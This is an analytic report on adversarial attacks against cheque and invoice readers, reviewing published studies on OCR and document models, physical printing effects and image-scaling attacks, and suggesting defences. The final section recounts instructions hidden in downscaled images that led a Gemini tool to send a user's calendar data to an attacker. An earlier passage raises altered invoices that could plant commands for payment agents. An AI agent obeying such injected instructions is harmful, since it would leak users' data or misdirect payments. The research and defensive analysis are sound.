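| Los Angeles group | Alleged | Name, address or endorsement | Over $8.1 million | At least $1.7 million |
| Albany group | Alleged | Copies designed to look identical | Over $1 million | No figure given |

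None of these seven announcements mentions a raised amount on a genuine cheque, but an older indictment from Oklahoma does. American Banker's *Oklahoma mail theft case offers lessons on bank fraud methods* reports allegations that a group changed the payee, and sometimes the dollar amount, on stolen cheques. The forged cheques totalled over $100,000.

Seven press releases are a poor sample of all cheque fraud, because agencies publicise large cases that ended in arrests, but they are consistent with FinCEN's ranking, which covers thousands of reports. A thief who steals a business cheque for $22,487 and changes the payee can take the full sum, so he has little reason to alter the amount. The payee of the $401 cheque already has a right to that sum, so he can gain more only by raising the amount.

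### The size of the problem

Banks' reports of suspected cheque fraud of all kinds have risen fast. FinCEN received over 350,000 in 2021, 23 per cent more than in 2020, and over 680,000 in 2022. Some of the increase may reflect greater vigilance, since a bank has to notice suspicious activity and decide to report it.

Companies also name cheques as the payment method that fraudsters target most. The Association for Financial Professionals, whose members manage companies' cash and payments, surveyed 465 of these specialists at American organisations in January 2026. The association's *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of organisations faced attempted or actual payments fraud during 2025. The figure was 58 per cent for cheques, 30 per cent for direct debits through the American clearing network and 25 per cent for wire transfers.

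The survey counts organisations, so a firm that stopped one forged cheque is counted the same as a firm that lost money on fifty. It also reports that 48 per cent of organisations with revenue under $1 billion and 66 per cent of larger ones lost money to payments fraud, but those figures include every payment method.

*Fed Signals Shift as Washington Targets Paper Checks*, by the payments news and research company PYMNTS, puts the share of organisations with cheque fraud in 2024 at 63 per cent. The drop to 58 per cent may mean little, because PYMNTS attributes its figure to a different study and a random sample of 465 would have a margin of error of between four and five percentage points anyway.

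Individual cases can be very large. Courts have now sentenced four men over the theft of $121 million in US Treasury cheques, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *3 Sentenced in $121 Million Theft of U.S. Treasury Checks*. A former mail carrier in Indianapolis received six and a half years for stealing cheques and selling them. *Former postal carrier sentenced to more than 6 years* (2026) puts that scheme at $20 million and about 6,500 victims.

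The number of cheques Americans wrote fell from 20.2 billion in 2015 to 16 billion in 2018, according to Federal Reserve figures in Digital Transactions' *New Fed Data Underscores How Far Electronic Payments Have Eaten Into Checks*. Their total value fell more slowly, from $29.7 trillion to $26.2 trillion, so the average cheque grew from about $1,470 to about $1,640. By 2024 consumers used cheques for 2.5 per cent of their payments, according to Greene's (2025) *Innovations in Payments Acceptance Play out in Consumer Check Use*. Americans made 236.6 billion non-cash payments that year, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that over three quarters of them were made by card.

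Businesses are slower to give up cheques. PYMNTS's *Why B2B Checks Still Move $15 Trillion a Year* (2026) puts the value of cheques between companies at $15 trillion a year. In the survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 72 per cent of organisations that use cheques planned to keep using them, and about two thirds of those cited their suppliers' requirements as a reason.

Alternet's *Expert fears Trump will try to abolish paper checks* (2026) describes an executive order, signed by President Trump, to end cheque writing by the federal government. Germany will end paper cheques at the close of 2027, and Australia by 2030. With fewer Treasury cheques in the mail, thieves would lose a target that appears in four of the cases above, but they could still steal the cheques that businesses send each other.

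The Federal Reserve also asked for views on the future of its cheque services. Governor Michelle Bowman publicly opposed the request because she thought it favoured closing them, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve Opens Door to Main Street's Post-Check Payments Future*. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced its prices for 2027 and changes to "streamline and adjust" the services. Banks will therefore need to read handwritten amounts for some years, though on a shrinking number of cheques.

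### Looking for an adversarial example among the cases

An adversarial attack on an amount reader would leave a distinctive mismatch between the cheque, which a person would still read as $401, and the bank's records, which would show a payment of $701. None of the prosecutions described above includes such a mismatch. FinCEN's list of sophisticated methods includes new accounts opened for fraud, romance and employment scams, and help from insiders, but no attack on the software that reads the cheque. Balkanski and colleagues had good reason to cite a real theft by their method, but they did not cite one.

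A fraud against a Chinese tax authority comes closer. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists it in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Starting in 2018, two people got through the face check on a local government's tax system by feeding it video made from photographs instead of live video from the camera. They then sent invoices from a shell company through the system and collected $77 million.

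In that case, criminals used image injection against a financial system for large sums. The attack did not involve an adversarial example in the sense used here, because a person watching the video would have seen the same face that the software did. Similarly, in the 2014 test of forged cheques in banking apps, the software correctly read a false image.

The lack of a recorded adversarial theft is weaker evidence than it may seem, partly because FinCEN's analysis covers only cheques stolen from the mail. It would not include the payee of the $401 cheque, who received it honestly, even if he altered a few pixels and collected $701.

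Banks may also record such a theft as a software error. When the writer of the cheque complains about a $701 debit, the bank looks at the image, sees $401 and corrects the payment. Staff who know that software sometimes misreads handwriting have no reason to examine the pixels around the figures.

A few thefts could easily go unnoticed among honest errors. The Federal Reserve Banks process about 3 billion cheques a year. If one in 10,000 went through with a wrong amount, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be 300,000 errors a year. Adding 300 adversarial deposits would increase that total by 0.1 per cent.

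Thefts on a larger scale would be easier to detect. Accidental misreadings raise some amounts and lower others, so a series of errors that all favour the payee would be suspicious. Mobile deposits also leave evidence, because the customer types in the amount and the bank can keep that entry. Someone who wants $701 for a $401 cheque would normally have to type 701. One such entry looks like a typing mistake, but a dozen on the same account would look like fraud, even to an investigator who knew nothing about adversarial examples.

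The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against a large ring than against a single payee who tried the method once or twice. A bank could look for such a payee in its existing records by pulling the deposits where the software's reading matched an inflated amount given by the customer. It could then compare the pixels around the amount, in both figures and words, with those on the writer's other cheques.

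## Attacks on newer readers of invoices and other financial documents

The software that reads financial documents has changed since the 2020 attack on commercial cheque readers. Newer models process a whole page at once, whether it is a cheque, an invoice, a receipt or a form. Some return all the text on the page, while others answer questions such as "What is the total?" Researchers have forced wrong answers from several of these models when they had a full copy of the model, but they have had much less success with less access. None of these researchers has turned a wrong answer into a payment, and no recorded cheque fraud has relied on an adversarial example.

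### From ten answers to free text

A digit classifier chooses among ten answers. A document reader writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a character, a word or part of a word. If x is the image, q is the question and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens, the probability of an answer is

P(y₁ | x, q) × P(y₂ | y₁, x, q) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x, q).

Each token a model writes depends on both the image and the tokens before it. Suppose a model writes 401 as three tokens, and an attacker gets it to start with 7 instead of 4. The second token then depends partly on the 7, so the model may not continue with 01.

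An attacker can aim at any string of any length, so 401 could become 4010. But a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs every target token and stops in the right place. Success also depends on the surrounding characters. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) explains that pixel changes that make a model read "include" as "exclude" may not make it read "internally" as "externally", although both attacks replace "in" with "ex".

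Newer readers also use language and layout. A model that has learned from ordinary text favours likely words, but this does little to protect amounts, because almost any string of digits is plausible. The model uses layout to pick out the total from the many numbers on an invoice. An attacker might therefore make it return the subtotal or the invoice number instead, giving a wrong amount even though every digit was read correctly.

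Some readers extract the answer directly from the image. Others first run optical character recognition (OCR), which returns each word with its position on the page, then use a second model to find the fields. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025) report in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* that this two-stage design remains dominant in practice because users can trace each answer to a place on the page.

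### A bank's experiment with finding fields on cheques

*Check Field Detection Agent (CFD-Agent)* (Halder, Tong and Wu, 2025), written by three U.S. Bank employees, describes a system that uses general-purpose models to locate nine fields on a cheque, including both amounts. Other software can then compare these fields with the customer's earlier cheques to look for fraud. Unlike the usual detectors, CFD-Agent doesn't need to be trained on large sets of labelled cheques, which are scarce because cheques are confidential.

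OWLv2, a model that finds objects matching a text description, first proposes boxes on the image, usually 25 to 50. GPT-4 reads the text in each box, and it also reads the whole cheque and extracts the contents of each field. For every field except the signature, the system then looks for the boxes whose text best matches GPT-4's reading of that field. If several boxes match, GPT-4 checks whether each one is in a sensible place.

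The researchers tested the system on 110 images of American cheques from the internet, some of them counterfeit. They measured GPT-4's reading by character error rate, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace divided by the length of the correct text. The rate averaged 5.1 per cent for the amount in figures and 6.1 per cent for the amount in words. It was highest for the magnetic ink line, at 13.4 per cent, although those characters are designed for machines. The system's bounding boxes overlapped the true ones by at least half in 79.6 per cent of cases, compared with 37.4 per cent for an earlier general-purpose method.

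A character error rate of 5.1 per cent is more serious for amounts of money than for prose. If every amount had six characters and each misread amount had one wrong, as when a model reads 401.00 as 701.00, about three amounts in ten would contain an error. Some errors may have been harmless, such as a missing comma, but a bank would need further checks before paying cheques based on these readings.

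Halder and colleagues present CFD-Agent as suitable for fraud detection and other banking systems, but they report only an experiment, not its use on customers' cheques, and they did not attack it. They note that GPT-4 produces both of the system's readings and is therefore likely to make similar errors in each. Similar errors help the system match boxes to fields, but they would be a weakness if a bank used one model, rather than two independent ones, to check the amount in figures against the amount in words.

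### Early attacks on text readers

Song and Shmatikov attacked Tesseract, the open-source text reader, with full knowledge of its model. They chose 120 pairs of words with opposite meanings and similar spelling, such as "ascend" and "descend", and set them in 16 fonts. In 14 of the fonts, Tesseract returned the opposite word at least 90 per cent of the time. They also made Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" in an email as "Thursday, May 21", and "5 minutes" as "50 minutes". Adding a zero in the same way to the total on an invoice would multiply it by ten.

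These attacks did not transfer to other text readers. One of them binarises its input, which removed almost all of the change. One altered word still fooled Tesseract after the researchers printed and scanned it, but it needed about five times as much distortion as its digital counterpart. Tesseract rejected many images with that much noise.

In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, Chen and Xu (2020) hid their changes in a watermark because faint noise is easy to see on a clean white page. They attacked a reader of Chinese text whose internals they knew, and one of their examples changed how it read a page from a listed company's annual report. Some of their images also fooled Tesseract, which they had not targeted.

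After *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham turned to handwriting. Their *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested TrOCR, which transcribes a line of handwriting token by token. Untargeted attacks pushed its character error rate above 100 per cent, which is possible because the model can add text that is not on the page. The targeted attacks tried to replace one randomly chosen token with the model's tenth most likely choice. Even with full knowledge of the model, the best of these succeeded on 25.7 per cent of images. In one example from outside the test set, the researchers changed "may not injure" to "may now injure".

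### Forcing an answer about an invoice

*Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attacks Pix2Struct and Donut, two publicly downloadable models that answer questions about a page without a separate OCR step. The test used 1,000 invoice pages with five questions each.

The attacker in this study knows everything about the model, including how it resizes the image, and the question it will be given. A supplier might be able to guess the question if a customer's software uses the same one for every invoice. The attack is a version of projected gradient descent, which is also used on handwritten digits. It changes the pixels in repeated small steps, each chosen to make the target answer more probable.

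The standard measure of error stopped improving before Donut gave the target answer, so the researchers designed another. For each token of the target answer, they took the gap between the model's highest score and the score of the target token:

gap = highest score − score of the target token.

The gap is zero once the target token has the highest score. The attack lowers the average gap over the whole answer, so it concentrates on tokens that are still wrong. The researchers saved each altered page as an image file and tested it on an unmodified copy of the model.

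| Model | Where the pixels could change | Largest change, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Target answer forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct | Whole page | 8 | Nearly 100% |
| Pix2Struct | Square patch in one corner | 96 | Almost 100% |
| Donut | Whole page | 32 | Just under 80% |
| Donut | Square patch in one corner | 96 | Under 20% |

These rates are for attacks that force one answer per page. The target answers came from a fixed list of phrases. Attacks on a single question used the first phrase, "No Answer". A company that received this reply would probably pass the invoice to a person. Pintore and colleagues write that the method "readily extends to any string, including custom amounts", but they did not test an amount.

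Only a test on amounts could show whether a wrong amount is easier or harder to force than "No Answer". It could be easier, since changing 401 to 701 requires only one new digit. But the attack also has to overcome clear evidence on the page for a particular number, while the model may readily reply "No Answer" when it is unsure.

The attack was less effective at controlling several answers on the same page. Its success rate against Donut was close to zero with two questions, while its success rate against Pix2Struct fell more gradually. This matters for invoices because the total has to agree with other entries. If an invoice lists $365 for goods and $36 for tax, any software that adds them up can detect that a total of $701 is wrong.

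Neither model read these invoices well before the attack. Pix2Struct scored 51 per cent and Donut 41 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit for close answers. Few companies would let either model approve payments unaided, so the results are better evidence of a weakness in this type of model than of a danger to a working payment system.

### When only the text comes back

An attacker who uses a reader through an online service sees neither gradients nor confidence scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far an attack could get with only the text returned by DeepSeek-OCR, a Chinese model that turns a page into formatted text. They ran a public copy of the model but did not use its internals.

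The attack first needs a number that shows whether a change has helped. The researchers compared each new output with the original text, using the ratio

ρ = 2M / (length of one text + length of the other),

where M is the number of characters in matching stretches. The ratio is 1 for identical texts and approaches 0 as they diverge. For 401.00 and 701.00, five of the six characters match, so ρ is 10/12, or 0.83.

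The attack then estimates which pixel changes would lower the ratio. It records the output with a random pattern of noise added to the whole image, and again with the same pattern subtracted. If the ratio falls more when the pattern is added, the attack moves the image in that direction. Each round tries four patterns, which takes eight queries, and a ninth tests the updated image. With 20 rounds and one query on the original page, the attack makes at most 181 queries per page.

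Testing patterns over the whole image avoids a separate query for every pixel, but both noisy versions often return exactly the same text. The difference is then zero, and the attacker learns nothing about that pattern.

None of the nine formal test pages met the researchers' standard for success, a ratio of 0.05 or less, which requires the model to lose almost all of the original text. A page of several thousand characters with one wrong digit would have a ratio above 0.999 and count as a failure, so these results don't rule out small errors such as a misread amount.

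The targeted attacks, which are more relevant to fraud, also failed. Attempts to replace short fields on the Chinese pages did not change the output at all. On a demonstration page outside the formal test, the model never produced the requested phrase, but its output shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151. On another, an untargeted attack sent the model into a loop that lengthened its output from 7,775 characters to 27,411. Even that page narrowly missed the threshold, with a ratio of 0.057.

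Sun and colleagues describe the work as a small, unfinished pilot on one model. They had not yet measured how much the output varies across repeated submissions of the same page, or compared their attack with random noise. They also warn that rounding and JPEG compression can erase the small differences the method depends on. The pilot used few queries, whereas the 2020 attack on cheque readers used about 10,000 per high-confidence success, even with confidence scores to guide it. The pilot is weak evidence that such attacks are impossible, but it provides no evidence that an outsider can already choose what a document reader returns.

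### Watermarks that disrupt the whole page

Researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University have since returned to watermarks with larger and newer models. In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) repeat the word "confidential" diagonally across a page and change only the pixels inside its letters, which cover about 8 per cent of the page. The attacker needs the part of the model that processes the image, but doesn't have to know the question.

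That part of the model turns each region of the page into a list of numbers. The attack compares the lists for the clean and altered pages, and adjusts the watermark to make them as unrelated as possible. It gives extra weight to the regions that have changed least, so that no part of the page remains easy to read. The model then has poor information for answering any question about the page.

The main test used 5,349 questions about 1,285 pages. Of the questions each model had answered correctly on the clean page, the attack made Qwen2.5-VL fail on 96.8 per cent and InternVL2.5 on 71.9 per cent, where failing meant giving a wrong answer, an irrelevant one or none at all. An ordinary watermark made them fail on only 4.0 and 8.9 per cent respectively, so covering some of the text explains little of the effect.

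Fifteen volunteers said they could read all the original text on about 98 per cent of the altered pages and on a similar share of pages with an ordinary watermark. This is better evidence of legibility than the limits on pixel changes used in most other studies, though the volunteers did not have to copy out any numbers.

The attack worked on Qwen2.5-VL even when the researchers kept the watermark mostly off the text. A defence that checks for odd pixels around the amount, like the one proposed for cheques, could miss changes elsewhere on the page. The attack was less effective on InternVL2.5 in this test, succeeding 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent when the watermark was near the text.

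The researchers also tried finished watermarks on models other than the one they had used to build them.

| Watermark built on | Tried on | Wrong answers with an ordinary watermark | Wrong answers with the adversarial watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5, large version | InternVL, small version | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| LLaVA, Mistral version | LLaVA, Vicuna version | 24.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, large version | Qwen, small version | 6.1% | 17.1% |
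| Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | 5.2% | 11.4% |

Attacks transferred well between some related models but poorly between Qwen and InternVL. An attacker would therefore need to know which family of models a company uses, and even that might not be enough.

Resizing also weakened the attack. On a smaller set of pages, its success rate against Qwen2.5-VL fell from 97.6 to 16.6 per cent when the researchers limited the longer side of the image to 1,280 pixels. A version prepared for several sizes still succeeded 32.9 per cent of the time. Against InternVL2.5, the original attack's success rate fell less, from 72.0 to 48.9 per cent.

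The attack does not control which wrong answer the model gives. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL answered "100,000,000 pounds" instead of 26,761. A company would probably stop a payment that large, and a supplier could not plan a theft around an error that might raise or lower the amount.

### Errors that begin with the layout

Han and colleagues also attacked MinerU2.5, which first divides a page into blocks and then reads each one. On a scale where 0 means a perfect transcription, its average text error rose from 0.06 with an ordinary watermark to 0.84 with the adversarial one. When the researchers gave the system the altered page with the block positions from the clean page, the error fell to 0.07. Most of the damage therefore came from the system's failure to find the blocks rather than from difficulty reading the altered text.

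Nguyen Tien and Le examined a similar weakness in two-stage systems, using forms, receipts and other documents. They shifted the word positions from OCR, replaced some characters in the text and altered the matching parts of the image, separately and in combination. They measured the effect with F1, a score that falls when a model misses fields or labels them wrongly.

Changing all three reduced the F1 score of a model called LayoutLMv3 by up to 29.18 per cent on forms. The largest reductions on two sets of receipts were 28.18 and 18.37 per cent. Shifting the positions alone reduced the score on receipts by only around 5 per cent. Replacing a tenth of the characters reduced it by more than 20 per cent on one of the two sets of receipts.

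A supplier controls only the invoice page and could not carry out these attacks directly, because most of the changes affect the data that passes from OCR to the second model. Someone with access to the company's system could change that data, but could probably also change the amount itself. The study is more useful as a measure of how far OCR errors spread through the rest of the system.

Nguyen Tien and Le did not test models that work without OCR, and they built their attacks with full access to a model. Some of the altered data also affected other models. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 6.83 per cent on one set of receipts, compared with 4.34 per cent after random changes, so choosing the changes deliberately added only a little to the drop.

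### How success depends on access

The studies use different models, documents and definitions of success, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the broad pattern is clear.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker tries to get | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Full model and the exact question, in Pintore and colleagues | One chosen phrase | Nearly 100% |
| The image-processing part of the model, in Han and colleagues | Any failure to answer correctly | 96.8% |
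| A related model, in Han and colleagues | Any failure to answer correctly | 66.3% |
| An unrelated model, in Han and colleagues | Any failure to answer correctly | 12.3% |
| Only the returned text, in Sun and colleagues | A chosen change to the text | No success |

The watermark study gives the best evidence that an attack's success depends on access to the model, because it tested the same images on several models. A thief needs the model to read a specific amount, which is harder to achieve than an arbitrary misreading, and none of the study's transfer tests attempted this.

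Full access to these models is also easier to get than a licence for a commercial cheque reader, because anyone can download Pix2Struct, Donut, Qwen2.5-VL or DeepSeek-OCR. If a company uses one of these models unchanged, an attacker can prepare an invoice on an identical copy without querying the company's system. The attacker still has to find out which version the company runs, what question it asks the model and how it resizes the page. Further training on the company's own invoices may also change the model enough for the attack to fail.

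### When software pays the invoice

Pintore and colleagues relate their attack to AP2, a protocol that lets AI agents start payments. They warn that a small change to an invoice could cause an agent to authorise a payment nobody wanted. They did not test this, as neither model was connected to a payment system.

Automatic payment removes a safeguard. A clerk who checks the reading against the page before paying will probably pay $401 on an invoice that shows $401, whatever the software returned. If an agent acts on the reading alone, the company may not notice an error until somebody compares the invoice with the bank statement. A reader that returns free text also creates a risk that a digit classifier does not. Pintore and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an altered page could make the reader return a hidden command, which another model might then follow.

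A dishonest supplier could more simply write $701 on the invoice. The reader would return that amount correctly, as the banking apps' software did with the forged cheques in 2014. An adversarial invoice helps the supplier only if a person or another system checks the visible amount and the payment agent relies on a separate reading. For example, a manager might approve the $401 on the screen, and the agent might then pay $701.

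The company can close that gap by attaching the approved amount to the payment instruction, so that the agent cannot pay a different sum. The company can also compare the reading with the original order. If the order was for $401, a reading of $701 will not match, and the supplier cannot alter the company's record of the order by changing pixels on an invoice.

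## What changes between the laboratory and a deployed cheque reader

In most of the experiments on adversarial examples described so far, the attacker had a clean image file, a copy of the model and many attempts. An attacker depositing a cheque has a paper cheque and a phone, sees little more than whether the bank accepts the deposit, and has to get one wrong amount past several checks. The table compares the conditions of the main experiments.

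| Experiment | Model access | Feedback | Queries | Form of the input | Readings to fool | Live system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks on MNIST | Full internals | Gradients | No limit | Grey-scale file | One digit | No |
| Balkanski and colleagues, single digits | Own models, outputs only | Scores | Up to 784 per flip | Black-and-white file | One digit | No |
| The same, Uruguayan amounts | Own model, outputs only | Scores | Up to about 50,000 per flip | Black-and-white file | One amount in figures | No |
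| The same, printed words in Tesseract | Public copy, outputs only | Scores | No stated limit | Black-and-white file | One word | No |
| The same, commercial cheque readers | Licensed copy, outputs only | A few likely amounts with scores | 10,372 per high-confidence success | Black-and-white file | Figures and words, with the same result | No |
| Pintore and colleagues, invoices | Full internals | Gradients | No limit | Image file | One answer | No |
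| Sun and colleagues, whole pages | Public copy, outputs only | Text | At most 181 per page | Image file, saved as JPEG | One transcription | No |
| Gjomemo and colleagues, forged cheques | None | Accepted or refused | One forged deposit per bank | Image file fed to the app | None, since a correct reading suits the forger | Yes, three banks |

The per-flip figures are for the plain version of SCAR. The only test on live banks did not use an adversarial example, so the only adversarial attack on two readings at once has not been tested on a live bank.

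### A mark 0.15 millimetres wide

An American personal cheque is six inches (152.4 millimetres) wide. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, one pixel covers about 0.15 millimetres of paper, roughly twice the width of a human hair. To carry out the 2020 attack on paper, someone would have to change about a dozen spots of this size in the figures and 15 in the words.

A pen is too coarse to make the pixel changes in the SCAR attack. A ballpoint line is usually 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres wide, so even the lightest touch covers several pixels. A pen also only adds ink, whereas SCAR flips some pixels from black to white.

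A printer can make marks that small. At 600 dots per inch, one pixel of the cheque image is between three and four printer dots wide. Putting the marks in the right place on an already written cheque is harder, because an office printer can easily misalign the page by a millimetre, which is more than six pixels. An attacker could avoid this by printing a whole new cheque with the altered handwriting, but would then also have to make a convincing counterfeit.

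The attacker does not control where the camera's pixel grid falls on the paper, so even a perfectly placed mark may not become the intended pixel. Suppose a printed black square is exactly one pixel wide, and the software blackens a pixel only when ink covers more than half of it. Over all possible positions of the grid, the square blackens one pixel 61 per cent of the time and none the rest of the time. If 12 such marks fell on the grid independently, all of them would register as black pixels in about 0.3 per cent of photographs. Neighbouring marks tend to shift together, which would raise this figure, while blur and uneven light would lower it.

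A square two pixels wide always blackens at least three pixels. Larger marks are therefore more reliable, but the attacker loses control over individual pixels and the changes are easier to see.

### What printing does to an altered image

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested how many adversarial examples still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They altered pictures of ordinary objects, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to the classifier. The table shows how often printing and photographing restored the correct answer when the alteration could change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255. Each experiment used 102 images, either drawn at random or chosen because the classifier had misread the altered file with at least 80 per cent confidence.

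| Attack | Restored, random images | Restored, confident misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Many small steps, any wrong answer | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely answer | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The crudest attack survived printing and photography best, because attacks with many small steps depend on finer patterns, which are more likely to be lost. For those multi-step attacks, confident misreadings were also more fragile than ones chosen at random. This is a problem for a cheque thief, who needs a high-confidence misreading to keep the cheque from going to a clerk.

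The figures understate the difficulty of a targeted attack, because an image counted as surviving if the classifier gave any wrong answer. An attacker who wants a cheque for 401 to be read as 701 fails if it is read as either 401 or 101, but the misread digit in 101 would still count as surviving.

Kurakin and colleagues also tested simpler changes to the image file. Adjusting the brightness or contrast restored the correct answer in fewer than 5 per cent of cases for two of the three attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored it more often, in up to 80 or 90 per cent of cases for the attacks with many steps.

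Ballots resemble cheques more than photographs of objects do, because in both cases software has to interpret marks on paper. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printed and scanned 144,000 altered images of ballot bubbles, which voters fill in to choose a candidate. Six election-security experts looked at printed samples to help set how large the changes could be without being noticed. For two of the four models, the table gives the share of bubbles read correctly, first from the altered file and then from the scan. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, and CaiT is a newer transformer.

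| Permitted change | VGG-16, file | VGG-16, scan | CaiT, file | CaiT, scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by up to 16 levels | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Any pixels, with a total change equal to 20 full flips | 50.0% | 70.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 20 pixels by up to 64 levels each | 53.7% | 100% | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| One pixel by any amount | 88.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Half of the test bubbles were blank and half were filled, so a model that misreads every blank bubble as filled scores 50 per cent. Printing removed the first attack's effect on VGG-16 but hardly weakened it on CaiT. The single-pixel attack in the last row had no effect on any of the four models after printing.

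Kamal and colleagues also compared the printed changes with the intended ones, using three standard similarity measures. None of the measures predicted which attacks would work, so neither an attacker nor a bank can tell from the file alone whether a printed attack will succeed.

These results are only a rough guide to cheques. The ballot models worked on grey-scale images, while a threshold in a cheque reader would remove most changes of 16 grey levels. The attacker also had full access to the models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) treats such access as realistic for voting machines because American guidelines require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks. Suppliers of cheque readers are not required to publish this information.

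Mahmood and colleagues point out two other advantages for someone attacking an election. All blank bubbles should look the same, so an attacker can use one altered bubble on many ballots, whereas every handwritten amount needs its own attack. A success rate of 5 per cent may also be enough to change a close result. A cheque thief with that rate would fail 19 times for every success, and a bank would have a record of each failure.

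### Preparing for many possible photographs

An attacker can improve the odds by designing the image for many photographs at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method called expectation over transformation. It looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

the average over simulated captures t of [log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))].

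Each t is a random combination of changes such as rotation, shift, resizing, lighting and noise. The first term rewards a high probability for the target answer after t is applied. The second penalises the visible difference d between the altered and original images, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At each step the attacker simulates a new batch of captures and follows the average gradient, so the method favours alterations that work under most conditions.

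On 1,000 images with randomly chosen targets, the classifier gave the target answer for an average of 96.4 per cent of simulated captures. The researchers also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times. The classifier identified the turtle as a rifle in 82 per cent of the photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59 per cent.

An attack that has to work under a wider range of conditions is easier to see, because it generally requires larger changes to the image, as Athalye and colleagues found. The same may be true of attacks on text readers, since the word that Song and Shmatikov printed and scanned also needed much more distortion.

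The original method needs gradients, which a licensed cheque reader does not provide. An attacker could instead test each candidate flip on many simulated captures and average the scores. If each test used 40 captures, as in the batches for the solid objects, 10,372 queries would become about 415,000. At one query a second on a private copy, these would take almost five days, so time alone would not stop the attacker. But the simulation would have to resemble the bank's processing, which outsiders cannot see.

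In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) replaced the simulation with a real printer and phone. After each step they printed the image, photographed it and measured the model's error on the photograph. They could not compute a gradient through the printer and camera, so they assumed that a brighter pixel in the file produces a brighter pixel in the photograph. They then used the model's gradient as if the two images were the same.

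The model read five of six unaltered printouts correctly. It read three correctly after an ordinary 12-step attack with changes of at most 4 levels, and none after the new method. Six images are too few to establish a success rate. The attack also had full access to the model, and any wrong answer counted as a success. Still, the experiment weakens the argument that printing alone protects a reader, because an attacker who can repeat the whole process can adapt to it.

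Attacking a deployed cheque reader would be much slower than attacking one in the laboratory. Without gradients, a thief would have to print and photograph a new image for every query. At a minute per query, 10,372 queries would take about 173 hours.

### Resizing can also create a false image

Resizing the cheque image can erase flipped pixels, but an attacker who knows how the software resizes images may be able to exploit that step. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explain how a picture can show one thing at full size and another after the software shrinks it. The simplest scaling method, nearest-neighbour, copies a regular grid of pixels and ignores the rest. An attacker can draw a second picture on those pixels alone, and it appears only in the smaller image.

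The share of pixels that affect the smaller image is at most

(kernel width ÷ scaling ratio)²,

if the software shrinks height and width equally. The scaling ratio is the old width divided by the new one, and the kernel width is the number of neighbouring pixels, in each direction, that the method combines. Shrinking an image from 5,000 to 1,000 pixels wide gives a ratio of 5. Nearest-neighbour scaling has a kernel width of 1 and uses 4 per cent of the pixels. A common method with a kernel width of 2 uses at most 16 per cent.

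On a cheque, the full-size image could show $401 in figures and words while the smaller one showed $701 in both. Each model would read the smaller image correctly, so the two readings would agree on the wrong amount. Comparing the readings, which made the 2020 attack much harder, would therefore not catch this one.

The attack stays hidden only when the software greatly shrinks the image. In a test with 36 people, most altered images escaped notice when the software shrank them by a factor of more than 5 using a vulnerable method. The bank apps in the 2014 test took pictures 1,600 pixels wide, so reducing them to 1,000 pixels would shrink them by a factor of only 1.6. The attacker would also have to inject the image, since a camera would not reproduce the hidden grid, and any straightening or compression before the resizing could destroy it.

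Keeping the image processing secret may not be enough protection. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) reports successful attacks on image services from Microsoft, Baidu and others that did not disclose how they resized pictures. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes how researchers used test patterns such as checkerboards and circles to work out how several AI products, including Google's Gemini, shrank images. They then hid written instructions in pictures, which in one demonstration caused a Gemini tool to send a user's calendar data to an attacker. But a bank's app gives its customers much less feedback than those products, which responded to each test image.

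None of these studies tested a cheque reader. A bank could defend against these attacks with area scaling, which takes fairly little computation and averages all the pixels, leaving none for an attacker to exploit selectively. Quiring and colleagues also propose replacing each pixel that the scaling method uses with the median of those around it, so that an attacker would have to change about half the pixels in each neighbourhood. Trail of Bits recommends showing users the image that the model receives, which in a bank would let clerks compare the resized image with the original.

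### What image injection bypasses

An attacker who injects an image avoids the paper and the camera, but not the processing that follows.

| Stage | Printed cheque | Injected image |
|---|---|---|
| Printer, paper and ink | Alter the marks | Bypassed |
| Lens, focus, light and angle | Alter the marks | Bypassed |
| Cropping, straightening and resizing | May alter the marks | May alter the marks |
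| Compression by the app | May erase the marks | May erase the marks, unless the attacker replaces the image after this stage |
| Binarisation | May remove or enlarge the marks | May remove or enlarge the marks |
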